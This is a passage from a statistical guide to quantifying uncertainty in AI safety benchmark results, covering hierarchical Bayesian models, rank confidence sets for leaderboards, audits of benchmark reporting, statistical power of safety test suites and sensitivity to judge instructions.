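| 0.9 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 5.8% |

Even when ρ is known, the limit depends on the assumption that unsafe rates follow a beta distribution across scenarios. If a few scenarios instead have an unsafe rate of about 41% and the rest have a rate of zero, the limit at a ρ of 0.4 is 2.4%, almost twice the beta-binomial figure. Safety evaluators probably worry most about this case, in which a model has a few serious blind spots.

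### What scenarios share in a hierarchical model

The beta-binomial model is a simple hierarchical model. The scenarios share $\mu$ and $\phi$, but each has its own $\theta_s$. One scenario's results affect the estimate for another only by changing the estimates of the shared numbers. If $\mu$ and $\phi$ are known, the estimate for a scenario with $Y_s$ failures is

$$\hat\theta_s=\frac{Y_s+\mu\phi}{m+\phi}$$

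For model A, with $\mu$ = 12% and $\phi$ = 1.5, a scenario with no failures in 20 variants gets an estimate of 0.8%, and one with 15 failures gets 71% instead of 75%. A scenario with only two variants and no failures gets 5%, because two results provide little evidence and the average has more weight. Statisticians call this method partial pooling and the movement towards the average shrinkage.

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution for how plausible each value of the shared numbers was before the test. Weighting each value in the prior by how well it explains the results gives the posterior distribution. A range that holds 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. With many scenarios and plenty of failures, the results outweigh any reasonable prior. With no failures, they provide hardly any information about $\phi$, so the modeled correlation between variants depends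 largely on the prior.

For benchmarks with more levels, analysts usually use logistic mixed models. These treat the log-odds of failure, $\ln[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, as the sum of an intercept and separate normally distributed effects for the harm category, the scenario and the attack template. Keller and colleagues use models of this type, and NIST reports that, on data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this approach often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

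The overall level in such a model, converted back from log-odds, is the unsafe rate of the median scenario, not the average rate. If the median scenario has a rate of 1% and the scenario effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the average rate is 4.4%. To get the benchmark's expected unsafe rate, the analyst has to average over the distribution of scenarios.

### Bowyer and colleagues' simulations

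The main evidence for using such models on small evaluations comes from Bowyer and colleagues. For each type of evaluation, they drew 100 true success rates and simulated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time.

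That average is over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so it doesn't show how much worse the results are when failures are rare. When the unsafe rate is 1%, 37% of 100-prompt samples contain no failures. For those samples, the normal interval is a single point at zero, which misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 63%.

The Bayesian model that alone had the right coverage on clustered questions is a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior on the average rate and an exponential prior with mean 1 on the concentration. The computer fits it in four steps:

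1. Draw 10,000 pairs of an average rate and a concentration from the priors.
2. Calculate the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts for each pair.
3. Redraw the pairs with replacement, with chances proportional to those probabilities.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redrawn average rates.

For model F, these priors give a 95% upper limit of about 3.4%. The fit needs more than 10,000 draws, though, because most draws have an average rate far too high to be consistent with 1,000 safe answers, and the rest provide only as much information as about 160 ordinary draws.

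Bowyer and colleagues drew their data from this same model, so their tests with other data matter more, but those tests changed only the average success rate. The clusters still followed a beta distribution with the same prior on its concentration. Under that prior, clustering is usually strong, with a median ρ of 0.59 and only a 5% chance of a ρ below 0.25. The tests with fixed success rates used 50%, 80% and 95%, so their lowest failure rate was 5%. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about benchmarks with a 0.5% failure rate, or those where all the failures come from a few scenarios.

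Arawjo's simulations confirm the warning about normal and bootstrap intervals in small samples but show less need for Bayesian methods. For comparing two models on the same independent questions, an adjusted normal interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. Arawjo did not simulate questions that share a scenario, so these findings do not address the result on clustered data.

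### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The analyst specifies one or more candidate models, checks whether their priors imply sensible results, fits them by Markov chain sampling, and compares how well they are expected to predict new data. According to the Institute's *Welcome to HiBayES*, the software reads Inspect evaluation logs and is for analysts who have already explored their data.

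The example closest to a safety benchmark uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents. Four models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 11,650 results, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Models usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than an otherwise identical binomial model. This is good evidence that repeated attempts at an agent task are strongly correlated, but it does not test whether the intervals have the right coverage, because nobody knows the true success rates.

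In another example, the framework estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding tasks, with a credible interval from 44% to 49%. The ordinary 95% interval for the same data is 44% to 50%, so the hierarchical model made practically no difference here. Luettgau and colleagues note that the credible interval is wider than the ordinary standard error and warn that the standard error invites overconfidence, but any 95% interval would be wider, because it extends about two standard errors to either side.

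Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unsafe when failures are rare. It treats two models as equivalent when one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model passes all 1,000 of its independent prompts and another passes all 50 of its own. With uniform priors, the intervals for their failure rates run from 0% to 0.3% and from 0% to 5.7%. The models count as equivalent under the rule, although the second could fail more than ten times as often. Two models should be declared equivalent only if the interval for the difference between their failure rates excludes any gap that matters.

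### How much the prior decides

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is subjective. Bowyer and colleagues answer that they use uniform priors on performance, so the benchmark results determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is not usually reasonable, since evaluators often know roughly how a model will perform. They recommend mildly informative priors, stated openly so that others can criticise them.

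Neither answer removes the problem for a clean result. In their GAIA analysis, Luettgau and colleagues give the concentration a prior with a mean of 10, which corresponds to a median ρ of 0.13. If we replace Bowyer and colleagues' prior with this one and change nothing else, model F's upper limit falls from 3.4% to about 2%. Both priors are defensible, and we can't tell from model F's results which is better.

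Priors taken from a capability test can distort the results more. Under the HiBayES prior in the coding example, the spread between domains is typically only 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Applied to scenarios with a median unsafe rate of 1%, this prior would put nearly all of them between about 0.8% and 1.2%, so the model would treat the 1,000 answers as almost independent. The prior for the overall level puts 95% of its probability between roughly 10% and 90%. Together, these priors would give model F an estimated unsafe rate of about 0.4%, which is above the rule-of-three limit for 1,000 independent prompts. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which would reveal both problems here.

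Results from older models on the same benchmark are a better source for the prior on ρ, although ρ can change from model to model. Without those results, an evaluator can report the upper limit under several priors, alongside the 5.8% limit that needs no prior. The same applies when there are failures but only five or ten scenarios.

### Are scenarios exchangeable?

Hierarchical models also assume that scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that before the test the evaluator has no reason to expect one to be riskier than another. A benchmark that mixes weapons requests with mild rudeness violates this assumption. A hierarchical model that doesn't account for the difference pulls the estimate for a dangerous scenario towards the average of many harmless ones. For example, with an average rate of 0.2% and a concentration of 10, a scenario with two failures in 20 variants gets an estimate of 6.7%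 instead of 10%.

The usual remedy is to add what the evaluator knows about the scenarios to the model, so that they need to be exchangeable only within a category. Luettgau and colleagues do this with task difficulty in GAIA. This works if each category has enough scenarios, but if there are only three weapons scenarios, their estimate will still come mostly from the other categories. Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap also assume exchangeability, because they treat the scenarios as draws from one population.

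Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but a safety team may care more about one bad scenario than about the average. The team should publish each scenario's raw failure count alongside its shrunken estimate, and test new variants of any scenario with at least one failure.

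## Confidence statements about ranks

Many people who consult a leaderboard look at the order of the models before the scores. In the running example, model A has the lowest unsafe rate and gets rank 1, but that rank is an estimate too. If $\theta_j$ is the true unsafe rate of model $j$ on new scenarios, its true rank is

$$r_j=1+\#\{k:\theta_k<\theta_j\}$$

or one plus the number of models that are truly safer. A rank confidence set is the range of ranks that a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

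### Why a rank is harder to estimate than a score

A model's unsafe rate depends only on its own answers, but its rank also depends on the other models' answers. Its rank can therefore be uncertain even when its rate is measured precisely. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranks five US commuting areas by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Albany comes last with a score of 0.331 and a standard error of only 0.002. Its true rank could still be fourth, because Jordan, one place above it with 0.413, has a standard error of 0.050 and may have a true score below Albany's.

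A small change in a model's true rate can also change its rank. If model C's true rate is 14.0%, raising model B's from 13.9% to 14.1% hardly matters to a user, but it moves B from second place to third. If the two true rates are exactly equal, chance determines the observed order, no matter how many scenarios are added.

Tied models also need a ranking convention. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for rank confidence sets, describes the options for two models tied for second place: both can be ranked second, third, or 2.5. The formula above ranks both second. The choice matters little for the confidence set described below, because the set is designed to cover every place that the tied models share.

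### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

As the earlier comparison of A and D showed, two models can clearly differ even though their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error, $s$. Their intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96$s$, or 3.92$s$. The standard error of the difference is only √2 × $s$, so a gap of 2.77$s$ is significant at the 5% level. If the scores have a correlation of 0.6, as earlier sections assumed for models that answer the same scenarios, a gap of 1.75$s$ is enough.

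Intervals that don't overlap show a significant difference if the reader chose the pair in advance. They are weaker evidence if the reader searched a large table for gaps. Two equally safe models with independent scores have non-overlapping intervals about 0.56% of the time, and a table of 20 models has 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally safe, the reader would find about one false difference on average.

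### Building a rank set from pairwise tests

The standard construction tests the differences directly and then counts:

1. For each pair of models, calculate the difference in unsafe rates and its standard error, with scenarios as clusters.
2. Convert each difference into a p-value.
3. Apply Holm's correction (below) to decide which differences are significant.
4. For each model, count the models that are significantly safer, $b$, and those that are significantly less safe, $w$.
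5. With $M$ models in the table, the rank set runs from $1+b$ to $M-w$.

Step 3 is necessary because five models make ten pairs. If all five were equally safe and each test had a 5% error rate, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be more than a quarter. Holm's correction sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/$K$, the next with 0.05/($K$ − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and counts only the differences before it as significant.

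To see why this works, suppose $K_0$ of the tested pairs are really tied. When the procedure first reaches one of them, at least $K_0$ p-values remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/$K_0$. The chance that any of the $K_0$ tied pairs has a p-value that small is at most 5%. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because the comparisons of A with B and A with C both use A's score.

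If every claimed difference is correct, each model's rank set contains its true rank. This is because a model with two truly safer rivals cannot rank first or second, and the same reasoning rules out the last two places for a model with two less safe rivals.

### The running example

The table shows the results of two-sided, unpaired tests on the five models. The clustered values use ρ = 0.4, which gives a design effect of 8.6, so each one is the naive z divided by √8.6. This division doesn't change the order of the pairs, so both columns have the same Holm limits.

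| Pair | Gap (points) | p, naive | p, clustered | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 28 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| B and E | 26 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.0056 |
| C and E | 24 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.0063 |
| D and E | 16 | < 0.0001 | 0.0079 | 0.0071 |
| A and D | 12 | < 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0083 |
| B and D | 10 | < 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| C and D | 8 | < 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
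| A and C | 4 | 0.0098 | 0.38 | 0.017 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.025 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.050 |

The naive tests give eight significant differences before stopping at the comparison of A and B. The clustered tests give three before stopping at D and E, whose difference narrowly misses the significance limit. The last column of the next table also accounts for pairing, using the same correlation of 0.6 between models' scores as the earlier comparison of A and C.

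| Model | Naive | Clustered | Clustered and paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| C | 2–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 4 | 1–5 | 3–4 |
| E | 5 | 4–5 | 5 |

With the naive errors, the ranking looks nearly settled. With clustered errors and no pairing, D could hold any rank, and the only remaining differences are that A, B and C are each safer than E. Pairing puts E last again and keeps D out of the first two places, but it doesn't separate A, B and C. How much pairing helps in a real benchmark depends on how correlated the models' scores are.

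These calculations use two-sided tests, which reject only equality, but a rank set also depends on the direction of each difference. According to Mogstad and colleagues, stepwise procedures like this one do not, in general, limit the chance of claiming the wrong direction. Their remedy is to treat the ten pairs as 20 one-sided hypotheses. With this change, the difference between A and C is no longer significant using the naive standard errors (p-value 0.0049 against a limit of 0.0038), and A, B and C all get the naive rank set 1–3. Both clustered columns stay the same.

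### One model's rank or the whole table

The sets above have simultaneous coverage, meaning that all five would contain their models' true ranks in at least 95% of repeated benchmarks. Marginal coverage is weaker because it requires only that one particular model's set contain its true rank in at least 95% of repeated benchmarks.

Marginal sets are often narrower because they need fewer tests. The developer of model E only has to compare E with four others. Three of those differences are clearly significant, so Holm's correction compares the last p-value, 0.0079 for D and E, with the full 0.05. E's marginal set is therefore rank 5 alone, although its simultaneous set is 4–5.

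A marginal set suits a developer or buyer who wants to know where one model ranks and chose that model before seeing the results. A leaderboard should publish simultaneous sets, because readers will scan the whole table. If it published 95% marginal sets for 20 models, up to one of them would be wrong on average. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) also warn in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that marginal coverage doesn't support selection after ranking. A company that tests ten versions of a model and advertises the marginal set of the best one is therefore overstating its evidence.

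### Joint intervals for scores or for differences

Outsiders often have only the published scores and their standard errors. *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations* (Klein, Wright and Wieczorek, 2020) describes a method that needs nothing more. It widens the individual confidence intervals until they all contain their true values simultaneously with the intended probability. If one model's interval then lies wholly below another's, the first model is taken to have the lower true score. Counting the intervals wholly above and wholly below a model's own gives the range of ranks it could hold.

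Klein and colleagues apply the method to average commuting times in the 50 US states and Washington, DC. At 90% joint confidence, Alabama's interval runs from 23.5 to 24.3 minutes. Twenty places have intervals entirely below it, 18 have intervals entirely above it and 12 overlap it, so the confidence set for Alabama's rank runs from 21 to 33. These sets are widest in the middle of the table, where scores are closest together. On a safety leaderboard, scores may instead be closest together at the top, because many strong models have unsafe rates close to zero.

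This method uses overlap validly because it accounts for all the intervals together and never treats an overlap as evidence that two models are equal. However, ranks depend only on differences between scores, and Mogstad and colleagues show that joint intervals for the scores cover those differences more often than intended, which widens the rank sets. In their simulations, these sets were never smaller than those based on differences and were usually much larger. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Ranking Project* now lists a 2024 version based on differences.

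In the running example, the score-based method is as precise as unpaired tests, giving the same rank sets as the clustered column. With five models, each needs a 99% interval. Using clustered errors, the intervals are 4% to 20% for A, 7% to 25% for C, 14% to 34% for D and 28% to 52% for E. The method cannot use pairing, so its rank sets would be no narrower even if the evaluator had every model's results on every scenario.

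Mogstad and colleagues do use that information. Their basic method, before any stepwise refinement, finds a single multiplier for all the pairwise differences. It simulates errors in the scores many times, using correlations estimated from the data, and each time records the largest standardised error among all pairs. The 95th percentile of those maxima replaces 1.96. For five independent models with equal errors, it is about 2.73, slightly below the 2.81 that Holm's correction requires at its first step. The advantage grows when the differences are strongly correlated, because Holm's correction must allow for the worst case.

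The *csranks* package does these calculations from a list of scores and their covariance matrix. For a safety benchmark, the matrix should come from a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios and uses the same draw for every model. The package assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, so it isn't suitable for a benchmark with ten scenarios or for models that almost never fail.

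### Why bootstrapped ranks mislead near ties

The cluster bootstrap seems to be an easier method. An evaluator could redraw the scenarios 10,000 times, rank the models each time, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Mogstad and colleagues note that the OECD has used this kind of bootstrap to report a "range of ranks" for countries in its PISA school tests.

Bootstrapping ranks works when the true scores are far apart. It fails near a tie because the redraws are centred on the observed scores, which already include random error. Suppose 100 models are equally safe and have independent scores with equal standard errors. One model scores two standard errors worse than its true rate. Its redraws are centred on that score, so its bootstrapped ranks run from roughly 50 to 100. The interval places it in the worse half of the table, although it is as safe as the other 99.

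Mogstad and colleagues prove that bootstrapped rank intervals can fall short of their intended coverage whenever more than two models are ranked. When a model is tied with others, the coverage tends to zero as the number of models grows. Sets built from pairwise tests avoid this because a tie produces no significant difference, which widens the set.

Neuhof and Benjamini compared the two approaches on simulated tables of 10 or 30 models, with 10 or 200 results per model. Their target coverage ranged from 90% to 98%, depending on the setting.

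| Method | Average coverage without ties | Average coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ranks | 98% | 66% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 99.9% | 98% |

Under their strict definition of coverage, if three models are tied for second place, each model's interval has to include ranks 2, 3 and 4 to count as correct. The bootstrap's 66% would probably be higher under a looser definition, but the bootstrap also fails in the proof by Mogstad and colleagues, which assigns a tied model only its best possible rank. Coverage of 98% or more means that many of the test-based intervals are wider than they need to be.

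Exact ties between different models are presumably rare, but a gap much smaller than its standard error behaves almost like a tie. After clustering, the gaps between A, B and C are all smaller than their standard errors.

### Ranks on a task that nobody has tested

An average can hide large differences between types of task. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore propose rank prediction intervals, which estimate where a model would rank on a new task. In a safety benchmark, the tasks could be harm categories. The method builds a rank set for each model on each observed task. For each model, it then sorts the lower limits of these sets across tasks and sorts the upper limits separately. The interval runs from a low value in the first list to a high value in the second.

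For example, they used 47 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU and allowed a 5% error within each subject and a 50% error between subjects. Each model's interval runs from the 12th-lowest of its 47 lower limits to the 36th-lowest of its 47 upper limits. This interval should contain the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time.

Adding questions to each subject narrows the confidence set for a model's average rank, and with enough data the set shrinks to a single rank unless models are tied. But a prediction interval stays wide if the model does well in some subjects and badly in others, which makes it useful to a buyer whose use resembles one category more than the average. In a benchmark of methods for tabular data, one version of a simple nearest-neighbour method ranked above five other models on the overall score, but its prediction interval showed that it was consistently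 near the bottom on individual datasets.

The 45% guarantee is low, although in simulations without ties the intervals contained the true rank 73% to 99% of the time. A stronger guarantee requires many tasks. With ten harm categories and a 5% error within each, the guarantee can't exceed 77% unless the intervals include every rank. With SORRY-Bench's 44 categories the limit is about 91%, but each category has only ten base requests, so most models would have wide rank sets within each category and therefore wide prediction intervals. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, which a regulator worried about a new kind of attack cannot rely on.

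### Ranks that depend on the prompt

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate a separate ranking for each type of prompt. Their data are about 140,000 human judgments from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Each model $i$ has a quality score that depends on the prompt's features, $x$:

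$$\theta_i(x)=\beta_{0i}+x^{\top}\beta_i$$

The larger the difference between two models' scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. The features are ten tags, such as code, mathematics and specificity. For any combination of tags, the method calculates intervals for all the relevant differences and counts how many exclude zero, as Mogstad and colleagues do.

Most of the marginal rank sets for the ten models are wide. On mathematics prompts, six of the ten could be first. But some sets are narrow. On prompts tagged only for specificity, Grok-4's set is just rank 1, while on problem solving it is 6–10. An overall ranking would not show this difference.

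The sharp results should be read with caution. The paper reports 100 marginal sets, one for each of ten models on each of ten tags, so up to five could be wrong on average, and readers will notice the most striking ones. Prompts often have several tags, so a ranking for prompts with only one tag depends partly on the assumption that tag effects add up. The analysis also splits multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treats them as independent. If one person's judgments within a conversation tend to agree, the sets are too narrow, just as they are when an evaluator treats scenario variants as independent.

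A safety evaluator could use attack templates or harm categories as the features. The evaluator would then have to compute standard errors by resampling whole scenarios, and three scenarios would rarely be enough to rank models within a category.

### Which models may be the safest

A buyer may care only about which model is best. Mogstad and colleagues also construct a set that contains all of the truly best models with 95% confidence. The simplest version keeps every model whose one-sided simultaneous rank set includes rank 1. In the running example, the clustered tests leave A, B, C and D in this set, and adding pairing removes D.

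The same idea works for the top three or the bottom five. Of the 36 OECD countries with results in the 2018 PISA reading test, all but seven could be ruled out of the top three. Mogstad and colleagues also ranked the 50 largest US commuting areas. On a simple measure of upward mobility, San Francisco's rank set was 1–4. But families choose where to live, so that measure does not isolate the effect of the place. A measure based on children who moved addresses this problem but is much noisier. On that measure, Seattle came first with a rank set of 1–44, and none of the 50 areas could be ruled out of the top five.

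Shanti Gupta's older method, from 1956, guarantees only that if several models tie for best, the set contains at least one of them. That is enough for a buyer who needs one good model, but a regulator who intends to treat every top model alike needs the set that contains them all.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough scenarios, even a gap of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant. An evaluator can prevent such small gaps from deciding ranks by setting a minimum meaningful difference, δ, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. Neuhof and Benjamini call δ an indifference margin in their MMLU study. The test subtracts δ from the observed gap before dividing by the standard error. With a margin of 2 points, the naive z for A and C falls from 2.6 to 1.3, so A, B and C all get the naive rank set 1–3.

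The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, or choose it on one part of the data and run the tests on another. When failures are rare, a ratio would be a better margin than a fixed number of percentage points. Two models with unsafe rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one point, but the second fails ten times as often.

Setting a margin does not make a non-significant difference evidence of equality. The clustered, unpaired 95% interval for the difference between A and B runs from B being 6.6 points safer to A being 10.6 points safer, so the two could differ by far more than 2 points.

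### Tiers

Many tables group models into tiers to avoid implying a precise order, but "not distinguishable" is not transitive. In the clustered example, D is not distinguishable from C or from E, but C is clearly safer than E. D could therefore share a tier with either one, but not both.

Evaluators usually form tiers by starting with the best model, adding each model that is not significantly worse than it, and beginning a new tier at the first model that is significantly worse. In the example, this produces two tiers, with A to D in the first and E alone in the second. Starting from the worst model instead puts D and E together and A to C above them, so D's tier depends on the starting point.

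One solution is to let groups overlap and list both, A–D and D–E. Another is to draw a line between tiers only where no rank set crosses it. In the clustered example there is no such line, so all five models form a single tier. With the naive errors there are three tiers.

Larger tables can have clear breaks. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank sets for 45 models from the Arena data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's set contained only rank 1. The sets of the next seven models all lie between 2 and 8, those of the following 32 between 9 and 40, and those of the last five between 41 and 45. The table thus supports four tiers, with most of the models in the third. These sets are marginal, and simultaneous sets might overlap across some of the breaks.

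Rank sets also leave out some pairwise results. Klein and colleagues describe three populations in which the one in first place has a noisy score and the other two have precise ones. The third is clearly behind the second, so it cannot rank first, but it may still be indistinguishable from the population in first place. A reader comparing two particular models should look at the interval for their difference, so a leaderboard needs to publish those intervals too.

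### Are wide rank sets any use?

A rank set such as "somewhere between first and fourth" appears unhelpful to buyers choosing a model and regulators making decisions. This complaint is partly justified, because rank sets omit the size of the differences between models. Model D's set of 1–5 does not show that its observed unsafe rate is twice A's, and D's developer could use the set to advertise a "statistical tie for first place". Neuhof and Benjamini recommend publishing the scores alongside the rank intervals for a similar reason.

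Simultaneous sets also correct for more comparisons than many buyers need. A buyer who decided in advance to compare only A and D needs no correction for the other nine pairs. Even without a paired analysis, the clustered interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 22 points, so this buyer has reasonable evidence that A is safer. This doesn't contradict the rank sets, which are wide because they account for ten comparisons at once.

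A buyer can still choose when the confidence set for a rank is wide. If A, B and C cost the same and the buyer knows nothing else about them, A is still the best guess. But if B is cheaper or works better, a wide set shows that A's lead on safety is weak grounds for paying more, which a single rank would not show.

False precision is a bigger problem for regulators, because a rule based on ranks can have serious consequences even when the ranks reflect noise. Mogstad and colleagues examine a programme in the Seattle area that helped poor families move to neighbourhoods in the top third for estimated upward mobility. They show that a neighbourhood's place in that group could reflect statistical noise rather than unusually high mobility. A rule that restricted the worst-ranked model on a safety benchmark would have the same weakness. In the clustered example without pairing, the evidence is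 enough to rule out A, B and C as the worst model, but not to tell whether D or E is. A limit on the unsafe rate itself would often be a better rule, since a model's rank does not show whether it is safe enough.

Lowering the confidence level doesn't necessarily make an imprecise ranking useful. For the noisy mobility measure, Mogstad and colleagues lowered the level from 95% to 5% and could still exclude only eight of the 50 areas from the top five. The level also made little difference in the PISA reading test, where countries at the top and bottom were well separated.

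Narrowing the sets requires more scenarios. By the earlier estimate, a paired test would need about 205 scenarios, with 20 variants each, to have a good chance of detecting the 4-point gap between A and C. The 2-point gap between A and B would require more than 750, before any correction for multiple comparisons. A benchmark's funders may reasonably decide that a 2-point difference isn't worth that cost, in which case the table should show the order of A and B as unresolved.

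## What audits of safety evaluations have found

Readers can calculate a clustered error bar or a rank confidence set only if they know which prompts came from the same scenario. Published evaluations seldom include that information, and most benchmark papers lack even ordinary error bars.

### How often papers report uncertainty

The largest audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure includes benchmarks with naive error bars, which ignore clustering, so the share that allowed for clustering is probably much lower.

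In the same review, 47.5% of the benchmarks added synthetic examples to increase their size. Even if every benchmark that reported uncertainty were among them, 31.5% of the 445 would have added synthetic examples without reporting any. Some synthetic examples are new items, not variants of old ones. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so it is weak evidence about current safety benchmarks. Its coding was also somewhat subjective. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

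*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an older and smaller assessment, reported less bleak results. It scored 24 AI benchmarks, most of them widely used. For 14 of these, developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. For the other ten, they did at least one of these, but repeated runs alone do not measure the error from the choice of scenarios.

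The broadest review of safety benchmarks alone is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which covers 210 benchmarks. Of these, 94% came with an acknowledgment of uncertainty, usually a disclaimer. Developers who tried to address the uncertainty mostly checked the reliability of the grading, for example by having several judges vote. Yu and colleagues describe reporting a single rate without a confidence interval as typical, and warn that their exact counts are only indicative.

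MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes an overall grade for each system in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) but withholds results by type of hazard or attack because it can't yet calculate a good margin of error for them. The automated judge still makes more errors than MLCommons intended, and a margin of error calculated now would account for sampling variation but not for those errors.

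To prevent misuse, the consortium withholds the transformed prompts and the record of which attack it applied to which original prompt. Without that record, outsiders cannot calculate a clustered standard error for a benchmark made of variants. The consortium could probably solve this without revealing any prompts by publishing each verdict with an anonymous scenario number.

### The power of eight test suites

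A benchmark can be too small for the comparisons people make with it. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, audited eight test suites by calculating their statistical power, the probability that each would detect a true difference between two models. In the main calculation, one model is unsafe on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. None of the suites came close to the 80% power that evaluators usually aim for.

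| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The lowest and highest figures come from XSTest and SafetyBench, neither of which is designed to elicit harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. HarmBench and AdvBench measure compliance with harmful requests, but each would detect the halved rate only about one time in five.

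The usual formula for comparing two independent rates gives the number of prompts needed per model:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 is the multiplier for 80% power. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,680 prompts, close to Kaur's 3,679. A two-sided test needs 4,670.

These results depend heavily on the assumed rates, because Kaur takes only the number of prompts from each suite. Kaur calls the rates "defensible rather than authoritative". If the less safe model fails 8% of the time instead of 1%, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

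Kaur's calculation also treats the two models as answering separate sets of prompts. If both answered the same prompts, and the safer model failed only on prompts that the other also failed, roughly 1,230 prompts would be enough. But the main calculation treats the prompts as independent. Suppose each scenario has 20 variants and ρ is 0.18, Noonan's illustrative value for a 1% unsafe rate. The design effect is then 4.4, and an unpaired comparison needs about 16,300 prompts from 813 scenarios.

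### What a clean result can show

The same suites are better at showing that one model's unsafe rate is low. Kaur considers a model with no failures in $n$ prompts and asks how far this should shift belief from an unsafe rate of $p$ towards a rate of $p/2$. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

$$\Lambda_0=\left[\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right]^n$$

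For AdvBench's 520 prompts and $p$ = 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For $p$ = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result provides hardly any evidence. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures but not about rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

The relative weight of a clean result and a single failure also depends on the candidate rates. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than a clean result shifts them towards the lower rate. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually produce about five failures.

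Clustering weakens the evidence from a clean result. In the extreme case, 520 prompts might consist of 26 scenarios with 20 variants each, where the variants of a scenario always fail together. The factor of 14 would then shrink to 1.14.

### Nine disclosures and the Claude 2 example

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures for leading AI models. Together, the nine documents gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one rate of harmful answers. None described how results depended on one another. Kaur leaves the full audit to a separate paper, so these counts are provisional.

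Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, a rate of 1.2%. These exact counts are not enough to establish the uncertainty in that rate, because the exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% assumes that the prompts are independent trials.

However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt (1,640 in total) and does not report in the card how many were harmful. If the other 324 prompts drew only safe responses, the share of harmful responses could range from 0.24% (one for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all 20). According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted about half of the model's sampled responses, which suggests a figure below the maximum.

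Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive responses, not prompts. The published count is closer to an any-failure score, which counts a prompt as failed if any of five attempts produces a harmful response. Listing the number of harmful responses for each of the four prompts would have let readers calculate both measures.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

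All these calculations treat the verdicts as fixed, but on HarmBench and many other benchmarks a judge model produces them. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of the judge's instructions affects the verdicts. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged these answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

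| Model tested | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
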